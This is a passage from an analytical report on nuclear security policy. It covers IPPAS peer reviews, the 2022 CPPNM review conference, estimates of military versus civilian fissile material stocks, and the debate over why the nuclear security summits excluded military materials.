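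The number of IPPAS missions is a rough test of whether subscribers host reviews regularly. Nilsson and colleagues recommend a cycle of four to six years. If 39 countries each hosted a mission every five years, they alone would need about eight a year. The IAEA had completed 74 missions by October 2016 and 112 by October 2026, or fewer than four a year worldwide. At most 19 subscribers can have hosted two missions in that decade, even if no other country hosted any. The pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall, and some subscribers may have chosen other kinds of review, but most have evidently not hosted an IPPAS mission every five years.

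Part of the reason may be a lack of reviewers. Nilsson and colleagues estimated that a general system would need about 20 missions a year, half to countries with nuclear facilities and half to countries with only strong radioactive sources. They thought the number of qualified experts was "nowhere near" enough for a large increase, and there was no formal process for certifying them. If the summits had made reviews compulsory, governments would also have had to pay for them and release their own specialists to conduct them.

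### Where every member faces review

Nuclear safety has stronger arrangements. Before each review meeting, every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety must submit a report on how it has carried out its duties. Meetings may be no more than three years apart. Other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers with the country's officials. The convention had 91 parties in March 2021, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023).

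This form of peer review is fairly gentle. It starts from the government's own account and includes no visits to power stations, and the other parties cannot penalise a country for poor answers. But a party cannot skip its turn without breaking the treaty, and its officials know that foreign specialists will question them.

Nuclear power station operators go further and send reviewers to each other's sites. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. Their teams, which include staff from other companies, spend a week or more watching how people run the plant. INPO evaluates each American plant about every two years, and WANO aims to review plants at least every four. Neither publishes its findings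 on individual plants.

Companies accept this for several reasons. After the two accidents, operators that had done nothing wrong faced stricter rules and public hostility, so each has an interest in how well the others perform. INPO rates plants, and chief executives learn at private meetings how theirs compare. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The American regulator can shut a plant down, so a company that ignores friendly advice may later face orders from the regulator.

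INPO and WANO deal mainly with safety and reliability, and these pressures work less well for the protection of bomb material. A successful theft would probably bring new rules for everyone, so operators share some of the risk. However, much civilian HEU is at research institutes and state laboratories, which do not compete for customers and may not buy commercial insurance. The damage from stolen material might also occur thousands of miles from the site that lost it. Nilsson and colleagues suggest creating the missing incentives, for example by letting good security count in a company's favour when it seeks insurance, export approval or long-term credit.

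### Whether secrecy rules out compulsory review

A security review can produce a list of weaknesses. If it leaks, a detail such as a gap between two cameras could help a thief, whereas a leaked report on a faulty valve embarrasses the operator. Under Article 6 of the CPPNM, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026), a party need not provide information that would endanger its security or the protection of its material. The Convention on Nuclear Safety also lets governments withhold details of physical protection. According to Nilsson and colleagues, the predominant view is that everything connected with an IPPAS mission is sensitive.

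The best reply is that reviewers already work under these conditions. They use what arms controllers call managed access, in which a host shows visitors enough to answer their questions and withholds the rest. IPPAS reviewers sign confidentiality undertakings, and at the end of a mission the IAEA returns or destroys the sensitive information they gathered. By 2016 France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all hosted missions, and the agency held its 103rd mission in the United States in 2024. Experts from rival states can serve on the same team. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russian and American experts both took part in a mission to Bangladesh.

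The Netherlands, Hungary and Canada have also published part of their results, the findings on their national regulatory systems. Nilsson and colleagues argue that this kind of information is rarely confidential, unlike the details of a particular site, and recommend a standard template so that other hosts could do the same. The IAEA shares lessons through a database of more than 500 good practices, but only with each country's designated contacts and only with the host's permission. The database covers what hosts do well, so countries can't use it to learn about each other's mistakes.

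Civil aviation offers a closer precedent for compulsory review. In 2002 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, began a programme of aviation security audits that covers all its members. Airports, like nuclear sites, have secrets that would help an attacker, and the organisation does not publish its detailed findings. Nilsson and colleagues wanted states to study these reviews as a model for the nuclear field.

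These examples justify keeping reports confidential but give little support for making reviews optional. A rule requiring every state to host a mission every five years would reveal only the dates of the visits. A government could also state publicly that it had carried out all the recommendations without describing any of them. Managed access may not work as well with an unwilling host. The countries that hosted IPPAS missions volunteered, and a government that resented the visit could show the reviewers very little while still meeting the formal requirement.

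Sovereignty also helps explain why there is no formal inspection regime. Laura Holgate, formerly of NTI, argues in her foreword to Barrow, Bowen and colleagues' *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (2022) that this absence is one result of the tension between national responsibility and other countries' stake in the outcome. She adds that the summits improved behaviour partly because governments expected to report back at the next summit, and that leaders have not replaced this expectation since 2016.

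### The 2022 review conference

The amended CPPNM provides for a conference of its parties, which might have become a substitute. The conference was due in 2021, five years after the amendment took effect, but the pandemic delayed it. Delegations from 106 parties met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, while Russian forces were occupying nuclear facilities in Ukraine. They had to consider how states were implementing the treaty and whether it was still adequate. Unlike the parties to the safety convention, they did not have to submit national reports for the others to question.

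The conference agreed that the treaty was adequate, and the largest nuclear powers supported that conclusion. Hiroshima for Global Peace quotes their positions:

- China considered the amended treaty "adequate under the current circumstances" and urged more countries to ratify it.
- Russia thought that it met present requirements and needed no new amendments. It also saw "no need for broad interpretations" of the text.
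- The United States had "determined that the amended Convention is adequate", but wanted states to keep reviewing their own security and to continue the international dialogue.

There was a practical case for this answer. A new amendment would probably have been ratified as slowly as the last one, and governments had reason to protect a consensus that the war could easily have destroyed. Case Lackner (2024), in *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection*, notes that observers broadly considered the conference a success, largely because the parties agreed on a final document. Still, the parties could have begun exchanging voluntary reports on their performance without changing the treaty. Russia's remark about broad interpretations suggests that Russia would have resisted even this modest step if others had presented it as part of the treaty.

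Since 2014, more parties have met the treaty's one reporting duty, the requirement in Article 14 to send the IAEA their laws and regulations. By the end of 2021, when the amendment had 127 parties, 64 countries had done so. At the last summit, 17 states had tried to make reporting easier. In the *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting*, they complained that overlapping requests for information were a burden and offered a single template that other states could use to answer them all. The 2022 conference encouraged the remaining parties to report without further delay. Even if every party reported, other countries would learn only what the laws require, not whether people at nuclear sites obey them.

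A majority of the parties have asked the IAEA's director general to call another conference. The treaty requires at least five years between conferences, so the next cannot take place before spring 2027. The United States said in 2022 that it should take place within six years, which would mean by spring 2028. The treaty sets no deadline, and a majority must request each conference.

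## Military materials and how large a share they are

Critics usually say that rules limited to civilian material leave out about four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable stock, but published figures run as high as 98 per cent. The figures vary mostly because people count different things, and one reasonable method gives only about two-thirds.

### What "military" covers

Counting everything outside civilian programmes as military follows the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap* (2015), which drew on a study group of former officials and other experts, mostly from nuclear-armed states. Under this definition, HEU kept for submarine fuel and old bomb components set aside for disposal are military material, even if the government holding them never intends to use them in a weapon.

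The Nuclear Threat Initiative distinguishes five types of military material. The table gives their estimated shares of all weapons-usable material at the end of 2011, from the organisation's *Building International Confidence in the Security of Military Materials* (2014), and the American custody arrangements, from its 2015 study. Civilian programmes held the other 15 per cent (the shares add up to 99 because of rounding).

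| Type | Share of world stock | Who holds it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Active warheads | 13% | The armed forces for most of a warhead's life; the Department of Energy during transport and maintenance |
| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 10% | The Department of Defense at its own stores; contractors at Energy Department sites |
| Naval fuel and reserves | 7% | The Navy aboard ship; contractors at Energy Department sites for reserves and spent fuel |
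| Declared excess to military needs | 11% | Contractors at Energy Department sites |
| Other non-civilian stocks | 43% | Contractors at Energy Department sites |

Less than a quarter of the world's material was inside warheads. The largest category is what remains after subtracting the others, and includes material in bulk storage, weapon components outside warheads and material for research. Governments publish too little about this category for outsiders to break it down reliably.

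The right-hand column shows that "military" describes the programme a material belongs to, not who guards it. In the United States, soldiers and sailors look after warheads in service and the fuel in ships' reactors, while civilians look after much of the rest. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States dismantles its retired warheads, one civilian contractor runs the site, civilian security contractors guard it, and the Energy Department oversees the security. In Britain in 2013, a contractor operated the Burghfield site, where the country builds and dismantles warheads, but Ministry of Defence police patrolled it. No comparable table exists for the other nuclear-armed states, so the American pattern may not be typical.

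### The share at the end of 2014

The Nuclear Threat Initiative used estimates by Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst in Geneva. The percentages follow from his tonnages.

| | World stock (tonnes) | Outside civilian programmes (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 1,366 | 1,330 | 97% |
| Separated plutonium | 507 | 226 | 45% |
| Both | 1,873 | 1,556 | 83% |

The two materials differ so much because research reactors and isotope producers need little HEU, while the countries that separate plutonium for power reactor fuel have accumulated far more than they have used.

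The total could be 140 tonnes too high or too low. Most of this uncertainty concerns Russia, which has never published how much HEU the Soviet Union made. In its *Global Fissile Material Report 2015*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms control experts from seventeen countries, finds that the uncertainty about Russia's HEU is larger than the entire HEU stock of any other country except the United States.

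Even if all of the extra 140 tonnes were military HEU, including it would raise the military share only from 82 to 84 per cent. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) separately arrived at a similar estimate of 1,330 tonnes of HEU and 238 tonnes of plutonium for the military stocks of the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the NPT. This agreement is only modestly reassuring, since outside analysts have to rely on much of the same incomplete public information about Russia.

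### Why other sources say 85 or 98 per cent

The figure of 85 per cent comes from an earlier version of the same calculation. By the Nuclear Threat Initiative's count, the world had 1,440 tonnes of HEU at the end of 2011, of which 1,400 were non-civilian, and 495 tonnes of plutonium, of which 240 were non-civilian. Non-civilian material therefore made up 85 per cent of the combined total.

The share then fell by two points in three years, partly because Russia was still diluting the 500 tonnes of weapons HEU it had declared excess. It converted about 30 tonnes a year to LEU for sale to American power companies and sent the last shipment in December 2013. Over the same three years, the estimate of civilian plutonium rose from 255 to 281 tonnes.

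The 98 per cent figure refers to HEU alone. It appears in The Intercept's *Obama's Nuclear Security Summit Neglects 98 Percent of the World's Bomb-Ready Uranium*, published the week of the last summit. The article cites the US Department of Energy for a civilian share of 2 to 3 per cent, which matches the HEU row in the table above. The headline is accurate about uranium, but applying the figure to all bomb material leaves out more than 280 tonnes of civilian plutonium.

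### Counting bombs instead of tonnes

Adding tonnes of HEU to tonnes of plutonium is a little odd, because a bomb needs much less plutonium than HEU. The IAEA accounts for this difference with a unit called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 25 kilograms of the U-235 contained in the uranium for HEU, and 8 kilograms for plutonium.

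Converting the HEU figures requires an assumption about enrichment. Most of the world's HEU contains 90 to 93 per cent U-235, so I have used 90 per cent throughout. The results are my own arithmetic and not a published estimate:

- 1,330 tonnes of non-civilian HEU contain 1,197 tonnes of U-235, or about 47,900 significant quantities.
- 226 tonnes of non-civilian plutonium make about 28,300.
- 36 tonnes of civilian HEU make about 1,300.
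- 281 tonnes of civilian plutonium make about 35,100.

Military materials account for about 76,100 of the 112,600 significant quantities, or 68 per cent. This is lower than their share by weight because a tonne of plutonium equals 125 significant quantities, a tonne of HEU equals only 36, and nearly all the civilian material is plutonium. Assuming a lower average enrichment of 70 per cent U-235 would reduce the military share only to 64 per cent.

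It is reasonable to count reactor-grade plutonium, which comes from the used fuel of power reactors, along with the plutonium that weapon designers prefer. The preferred kind contains more than 90 per cent of the isotope Pu-239, while reactor-grade plutonium typically contains 50 to 60 per cent. But reactor-grade plutonium works even in a first-generation bomb design, according to IPFM specialists in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

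Both percentages are correct. Tonnage better measures how much material the civilian rules don't cover, while significant quantities better measure how many bombs someone could make from it. Neither measures how easy the material would be to steal.

### The newest estimates

The same appendix lists stocks by country at the beginning of 2025. IPFM used to sort material simply into civilian and non-civilian. Its main category is now material in weapons or available for them, which excludes naval reserves and anything a government has promised not to use in weapons. The figures below are in tonnes, with some rounding.

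| Holder | HEU | In or available for weapons | Separated plutonium | In or available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 88 | 38 |
| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3 |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| India | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| North Korea | Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 |
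| States without nuclear weapons | Over 4 | 0 | 44 (Japan) | 0 |
| World | 1,240 | 1,100 | 565 | 140 |

Russia and the United States own about 93 per cent of the material that is in weapons or available for them. An agreement on military materials would therefore cover little of this material unless both countries joined, and Russia did not attend the last summit. Britain has more plutonium than the United States, but nearly all of it is civilian.

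The American and British figures for weapon material rest on official data. Most of the others are outside estimates, and some are very uncertain. The estimate of 672 tonnes of HEU for Russia could be 120 tonnes too high or too low, a margin of about 4,300 significant quantities on the same 90 per cent assumption. For France, a 2014 analysis suggests that the true figure for weapon-grade HEU may be between 4 and 12 tonnes, because one enrichment plant may have been smaller and run for less time than analysts had thought.

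IPFM's main category, material in or available for weapons, makes up 69 per cent of the world's material. This is not comparable with the 83 per cent for 2014, because the older definition also covers naval fuel and excess material. Applying the older definition to the new figures requires some assumptions, which are again my own. Non-civilian plutonium comes to about 229 tonnes: 140 tonnes in or available for weapons, 49 tonnes that the United States has declared excess, and 40 tonnes that Russia undertook not to use in weapons. Civilian HEU is between 10 and 30 tonnes, depending on how one classifies American reserves for research reactors and the material at Russian research sites. Military materials are then 80 or 81 per cent of the total by weight and about 63 per cent when measured in significant quantities.

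Several governments report their civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year, and the United States includes its 49.4 tonnes of excess plutonium in these reports. Most of it is probably still in weapon components, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Adding up the declarations would therefore count this plutonium as civilian.

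International inspectors do not check all civilian material. Russia does not open its declared civilian plutonium to IAEA inspection, and Britain's has not been under the European inspection system since the country left the EU. Only about 170 of the world's 1,805 tonnes, or 9 per cent, are under international safeguards or bilateral monitoring. That figure includes 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that American inspectors have the right to monitor but probably do not visit at present.

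### What has changed since 2014

The HEU estimate is 126 tonnes lower than the one for the end of 2014, but the real stock has probably fallen by less. The new tables cover only unirradiated material, which has not been in a running reactor, whereas the older naval category also included spent fuel. Once the US Navy loads HEU into a submarine and starts the reactor, the new tables exclude that uranium, although most of it still exists.

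Some of the reduction is real, since the United States had about 40 tonnes of HEU left to blend down at the end of 2014 and about 16 ten years later. The annual changes are now small. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, put the American stock at 481 tonnes at the start of 2024 and 476 a year later. More than half of the drop came from the naval reserve. Russia has declared no HEU excess beyond the 500 tonnes it finished diluting in 2013.

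Civilian plutonium has meanwhile grown by about 55 tonnes, to about 336 tonnes. France added 3 tonnes in 2024 and Russia just over 1, while Britain closed its last plant for separating plutonium in 2022. Non-civilian plutonium has hardly changed. The military share has therefore fallen more because the civilian stock has grown than because governments have disposed of military material.

A few countries are still adding to their military stocks. India makes plutonium for weapons and HEU for submarine reactors, Pakistan makes both materials for weapons, and Israel probably still makes plutonium. The amounts are small compared with the Russian and American stocks, but Pakistan's total of about 620 kilograms of plutonium is enough for more than 75 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

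Iran's HEU does not count as military material because the country has no declared weapons programme. In May 2025 the IAEA estimated the stock at 409 kilograms, enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The agency has not had the material under safeguards since the Israeli and American attacks that began the following month.

The largest change concerns material that governments had set aside. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, Russia and the United States were each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025, so it is uncertain what will happen to 25 tonnes it had promised not to use for military purposes. The United States ended its programme for diluting and burying surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. If companies turn it into reactor fuel, it will be counted as civilian rather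 than military material.

France cut its arsenal in the 1990s and kept the material from the dismantled warheads. According to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026), the French government has now said it will use this material to make new weapons as necessary.

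## Why military materials were left out, and the dispute over it

The summit leaders never formally excluded military materials. In 2010 they affirmed that states must keep all nuclear materials secure, "which includes nuclear materials used in nuclear weapons", and they repeated this at each later summit. But according to *Improving the security of all nuclear materials*, a study for the Swiss government by Fitzpatrick, Sokova and colleagues (2016), all the specific commitments in the gift baskets and national pledges concerned civilian materials. A possible exception is INFCIRC/869, the joint pledge of 2014, because its drafters did not say which materials they meant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Policy* tutorial answers "Technically, yes" to the question of whether the summits covered non-civilian materials.

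### Where the legal texts draw the line

The division between civilian and military material is older than the summits. The 1979 CPPNM applies to nuclear material in peaceful use. Its parties mentioned military material only in the preamble, where they said they understood that it "is and will continue to be accorded stringent physical protection". They assumed that governments were already protecting this material, and a preamble does not oblige governments to do so.

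In the 2005 amendment, the parties made the exclusion explicit. Under Article 2(5), the convention "shall not apply to nuclear material used or retained for military purposes", nor to any "nuclear facility containing such material". They also stated in the amended preamble that the state that possesses military material is responsible for protecting it.

The word "retained" extends the exclusion to material that nobody is using, such as HEU in a naval reserve. The phrase about facilities matters because many sites do both military and civilian work. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes and dismantles components for American thermonuclear warheads, but it also supplies HEU for research reactors and medical isotope production. Russia's Mayak complex made weapon components until at least 2014 and separates plutonium from the used fuel of civilian power stations. On a literal reading, Article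 2(5) exempts such a facility from the treaty's rules on sabotage, even if some of the material inside is civilian.

The IAEA's recommendations in INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 are meant for civilian material, but a government can apply them to its military stocks without a new agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points to section 1.18, under which "States may decide whether or not to extend the publication's use to other purposes". Britain told the Resolution 1540 committee in 2013 that security at its non-civil sites was in line with this guidance.

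The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism also excludes some military programmes. Under its terms of reference, none of its activities "involves the military nuclear programs" of the five nuclear-armed states in the NPT. Read literally, this does not exclude the programmes of India, Israel and Pakistan, three countries that are also partners, though it is hard to believe anyone intended this. Officials from military programmes have often attended the meetings anyway.

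Some officials insisted to Fitzpatrick and colleagues that the IAEA should deal only with civilian materials. The one legal obstacle is a clause in the agency's statute that forbids it to further "any military purpose". The researchers argue that preventing theft does not further such a purpose. The agency has also handled weapons material before, when it accounted for the material left from South Africa's dismantled bomb programme. The researchers concede that politics is a greater obstacle than law.

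### The reason given in 2014

According to an official fact sheet from the 2014 summit, quoted by The Intercept, the participants left out military stocks because these were "a sensitive issue" and raising them might have held up progress on civilian material. This reason concerns bargaining, and the quoted passage includes no argument that military stocks were safe or mattered less.

Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Obama's coordinator for defence policy, gave a similar account, which Guarino (2014) reported the week before the summit in *Nuclear Summit Not Expected to Advance Military-Grade Security*. She said that the subject had been "very hard to talk about" because most countries guard military information closely, but that the United States was "driving a discussion" and Britain was "quite supportive". Bunn told Guarino that the Dutch hosts had wanted specific language on military materials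 in the communiqué, but had weakened it when other countries resisted.

Excluding military materials suited the summits' most successful method, which was removing material altogether. Governments could give up civilian HEU because, in Bunn's words, there "really isn't any civilian need for HEU anymore". They intend to keep most of their military stocks, so a summit could mainly have asked them to guard those stocks better. The same diplomatic effort probably achieved more with civilian material than it would have with military stocks.

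Whether including military materials would have driven nuclear-armed states away is less clear. The closest test was the Dutch draft. Some governments objected, the hosts weakened the wording, and the summit went ahead. A demand for firm pledges might have met much stronger resistance. But gift baskets did not need consensus, so the fear of a boycott explains the vague communiqués better than it explains why no group of willing states made a joint pledge on these materials.

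### The argument from security

The fullest case for covering military materials came from the study group that the Nuclear Threat Initiative convened in 2015. Its members included two former heads of US Strategic Command, a former commander of France's strategic air forces and a former chief of the Russian directorate that guards nuclear weapons. They took part as individuals and did not necessarily agree with every conclusion. The argument has three premises:

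1. Terrorists will take material from wherever it is easiest to steal, whatever its owner calls it.
2. Military sites have had serious security failures, so nobody should assume that their stocks are safe.
3. Governments can give others confidence in the security of these stocks without revealing secrets.

If all of this is true, there is little reason to exempt most of the world's weapons-usable material from the standards and reviews that apply to the rest.

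### What a thief would look for

Nobody seriously disputes that a terrorist would be indifferent to who owned the material. But such a thief would go to the weakest site, which may well be a civilian one. In 2016, several countries with civilian stocks still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities. On this view, the summits were right to start with civilian sites, even though those sites hold much less material than military ones.

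The type of material, however, is a reason to include military stocks. HEU allows a simple "gun-type" bomb, in which one piece of uranium slams into another. A plutonium bomb has to crush its core to a higher density, which is much harder to engineer. A terrorist group would therefore probably prefer HEU, and nearly all HEU is military.

Material can also change category without becoming less dangerous. HEU from a dismantled warhead may go into a store and then to a plant that dilutes it, and its guards and the rules they follow may change along the way. Fitzpatrick and colleagues consider the risk usually highest during such moves. They cite a standard that the US National Academies proposed in 1994, which called for guarding surplus plutonium almost as strictly as an intact weapon until its disposal was complete. Excluding material because of its purpose fits badly with this standard, since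 the purpose can change long before the material becomes less dangerous.

South Africa shows that the distinction between civilian and military material can mean little. The Pelindaba research centre is civilian, but it stores hundreds of kilograms of HEU from the country's former weapons programme. In November 2007 two armed groups attacked the site at the same time. One got past the fence and its alarms and reached the emergency operations centre, where the attackers shot an employee. They fled when they met resistance and did not reach the HEU.

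### Failures at military sites

In one of the most alarming cases, in 2007, personnel at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The aircraft sat overnight, flew 1,500 miles to a base in Louisiana, and sat there until a maintenance crew noticed the missiles, which had gone unguarded for 36 hours.

In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12. They cut through four fences, reached the outside of the building that holds America's main store of HEU, sprayed slogans on the walls and hammered at the concrete. Accounts differ on how long this took:

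| Source | Time given | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept | Half an hour | From the break-in to the arrest |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Nearly an hour and a half | On the compound before a guard noticed and arrested them |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Around two hours | Inside the perimeter |

*Addressing Military Nuclear Materials Beyond the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* (Ratz and Roth, 2016) also gives nearly 90 minutes and cites the report of the Energy Department's inspector general. Its figure is not fully independent of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's, since Ratz worked there and took part in its study. Sources may disagree partly because they start timing at different fences. About 90 minutes is the best supported figure, but the intruders did not go undetected for that long. They set off several alarms, and the guards failed to respond properly. The inspector general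 described "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms" and failures to maintain critical equipment.

The following year, as many as 50 Ministry of Defence police officers in Britain faced investigation for allegedly sleeping on duty or skipping patrols at Burghfield, the warhead assembly site. Fitzpatrick and colleagues place this case at Aldermaston, another site of the same organisation, but both the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Ratz and Roth name Burghfield.

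These cases show that military ownership alone does not make stocks secure. Too little is public for anyone to judge whether military sites are worse guarded than civilian ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative itself says that nobody was in a position to steal nuclear material at Y-12 or Burghfield. Most of the well-documented cases come from the United States and Britain, where investigators and journalists publish more, so the record probably understates problems elsewhere. In 2013 a French newspaper described access controls at the Île Longue submarine base that "a child of 12 could reproduce". Militants attacked Pakistani bases thought to be connected with nuclear weapons several times between 2007 and 2012, but never reached their interiors.

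It is also uncertain how much an international standard would have helped. The US government says that its rules for military materials meet or exceed the IAEA's recommendations. If that was already true in 2012, the rules at Y-12 were adequate but people did not follow them. Realistic tests and outside reviewers might have exposed this, but another set of written requirements probably would not have.

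Older cases in Russia are stronger evidence, because thieves did get away with material. In 1993 they stole two fuel rods containing 1.8 kilograms of HEU, enriched to 36 per cent, from a naval base near Murmansk. In another case, they took 4.5 kilograms, enriched to 20 per cent, from a shipyard, and the navy noticed only because someone had left the storeroom door open. Together the two thefts yielded about 1.5 kilograms of U-235, or 6 per cent of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Most of the thieves were naval officers or contractors. The thefts happened in the disorder that followed the Soviet collapse, so they are weak evidence about Russian security today, but they show that insiders can steal military material even when sailors are in charge of it.

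### Confidence without revealing secrets

Secrecy protects military sites from enemies as well as thieves. A government with a small arsenal may fear that an enemy would use details of its storage sites to plan an attack. Lieutenant-General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation that controls Pakistan's military nuclear programme, suggested that other countries take Pakistan's "solemn word for it".

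The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Non-Paper*, a discussion paper for officials, points out that not all military materials and sites are inherently sensitive. Surplus HEU waiting for dilution reveals much less about a country's defences than a deployed warhead does, and advocates of disclosure do not ask for details such as guard rosters. Governments have already published some information without obvious harm. The United States and Britain, for example, have declared their military stocks of plutonium and HEU. After the Y-12 break-in, the American government published its inspector general's findings, which other countries could use to check their own sites.

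The information that is safest to disclose is often the least reassuring. Neighbours who know how many tonnes of highly enriched uranium a country owns still don't know how well it is guarded. Governments that already trusted each other to some extent have had more useful exchanges in private. In 2014 the United States hosted one with its allies Britain and France. India and Pakistan would find it much harder to exchange the same information, since each would worry about what the other's armed forces might do with it.

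### What the United States and Russia did together

The closest thing to a system for protecting military materials was an arrangement between the two largest holders, the United States and Russia. The American programme, often called Nunn–Lugar after the senators who sponsored it, began in 1991. At first it mainly helped Russia move, store and eliminate surplus tactical weapons, with equipment such as armoured blankets and containers for nuclear material. Loukianova describes how cooperation came to include better protection and accounting for HEU and plutonium, and work on security culture at military and civilian facilities.

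This went further than anything the summits attempted. Americans visited Russian sites to confirm that the improvements they paid for were in place. From 2008 to 2013 Britain joined the two countries in a series of exchanges, and officials visited American and Russian sites that held military materials, including Y-12. In an earlier project called the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a way to verify weapons material declared surplus without revealing its classified characteristics. When the agency's board discussed the project in June 1999, nobody seriously challenged the IAEA's involvement.

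A defender of the summits could reasonably call this a division of labour. About fifty leaders dealt with civilian stocks scattered across many countries, while the two governments that owned most of the military material worked on it together. This left out military material in the other nuclear-armed states, although they held much less of it.

The arrangement had weaknesses even while it lasted. Most of the help went to Russia, which also had to accept foreign visits. Police seized HEU in Paris in 2001 and in Moldova in 2011, after many of the upgrades, and some reports trace it to Mayak. The material may have left before the upgrades, so the seizures do not prove that the upgrades failed.

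The larger problem was that the cooperation depended on good relations. Most of it ended around 2014, and by July 2016, according to Ratz and Roth, it had "effectively stopped" apart from a few activities, such as returning HEU fuel from third countries. They proposed a partnership in which both sides would exchange methods and attend each other's training without necessarily opening sensitive sites. The summits had produced nothing that could take over the old programme's work on military stocks.

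### The argument from disarmament

A group of states led by Brazil also objected to the neglect of military materials, but for a different reason. They issued a joint statement called "In larger security" at the 2014 summit, and sixteen states signed a second version in 2016. The signatories included Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa.

The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016) argued that nuclear security "cannot be strengthened" by efforts confined to the relatively small quantity of material in peaceful use. As long as nuclear weapons and weapons-grade materials exist, terrorists might obtain them. The signatories concluded that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons could guarantee that nobody used them, and claimed a right to demand "decisive steps to secure, reduce and irreversibly eliminate" the arsenals.

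Someone can accept the security argument and reject the disarmament argument. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposals would let a government keep every warhead if it guarded them well and gave others some evidence of this. The Brazilian-led group would object even to a perfectly guarded arsenal. Both programmes favour eliminating surplus material, which leaves less to steal. They can also conflict for a time, because dismantling a warhead moves its HEU or plutonium through more sites, where more people handle it.

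Martin Malin of Harvard replied a few days after the 2016 summit, in the Belfer Center's *The gift of reminding everyone that disarmament still matters*. He agreed that the signatories had identified a real gap and that they understandably resented the "do-as-we-say-not-as-we-do" attitude of nuclear-armed states. But he argued that civilians still held hundreds of bombs' worth of HEU and plutonium, some of it poorly protected, and that it would be foolish to neglect this material until the world had disarmed.

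He also thought the group would have been more persuasive if its members had done all they could at home. Nine of the sixteen, including Brazil, had not joined the 2014 pledge on IAEA recommendations and peer review. Six, again including Brazil, were not bound by the amended CPPNM. Egypt had not ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, although the group complained that the treaty was not in force.

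The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not refute the signatories' point about military stocks, which would be just as true if Brazil had joined everything. Malin's point about civilian material is stronger. The claim that nuclear security cannot be strengthened by dealing with civilian stocks alone is exaggerated, because a country that has shipped out its last HEU has none left to steal.

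The signatories and Malin also disagreed about what must come first. The signatories saw disarmament as the way to security. Malin, following Bunn, argued that states will not give up their arsenals while they believe that an enemy's agents could steal enough material to make it a nuclear power overnight. If so, better security for military stocks is a condition of disarmament, and a government that wants abolition has reason to support it now.

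Linking nuclear security to disarmament made diplomacy harder. At the IAEA's 2015 General Conference, members adopted a Swiss proposal that the nuclear security resolution include a paragraph calling for further progress on disarmament. The five nuclear-armed states in the NPT considered this inappropriate. A government reluctant to discuss the security of its military materials could now object that the discussion was really about disarmament.

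### The proposals of 2015

In November 2015, a few months before the last summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended, as a general rule, that military material have at least the same protection as civilian material with similar nuclear properties. It also suggested several ways to put this into practice and reassure other countries.

- **A military gift basket.** The participating states would reaffirm their duty to protect all nuclear materials and promise to meet or exceed INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 for military stocks. Each would then add its own list of steps, such as training exercises or new regulations.
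- **Trusted agents.** If a country could not admit foreign reviewers, a respected expert from that country or one of its allies would examine the site and vouch for its security.
- **A technical working group.** The organisations that guard military materials in different countries would meet to share methods and run exercises. Countries without such materials could attend some of these as observers.

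The gift basket was the most practical of these, because a state could join without opening any site and could leave sensitive measures off its list. But this would also have given outsiders little way to check. A trusted agent could see more, but would convince mainly those who already trusted the host. An Indian official, for example, is unlikely to be reassured by an expert Pakistan has chosen.

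The working group might have improved security without convincing anyone outside it, since guards can learn from each other in private. The Fissile Materials Working Group, a coalition of nongovernmental experts, proposed a similar forum for the five nuclear-armed states in the NPT, which Britain, France and the United States could start without the other two if including all five proved too difficult. Fitzpatrick and colleagues later suggested adding India and Pakistan to the five.

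### What governments did with them

The United States tried and failed to gather support for a joint statement on military materials at the 2016 summit. The consensus rule cannot explain this failure, since even Britain, France and the United States, which had shared practices two years earlier, did not produce a joint statement.

The American government acted alone instead. In a document in the Nuclear Security Summit's *2016 Fact Sheets* (2016), it described protecting its military materials with measures such as physical barriers, staff checks and performance tests. It stated that its standards for storage, use and transport "meet or exceed" INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, which is almost exactly what the proposed gift basket would have required. It also released new figures showing that its HEU fell from 740.7 tonnes in 1996 to 585.6 in 2013, and said it valued research into running naval reactors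 on LEU.

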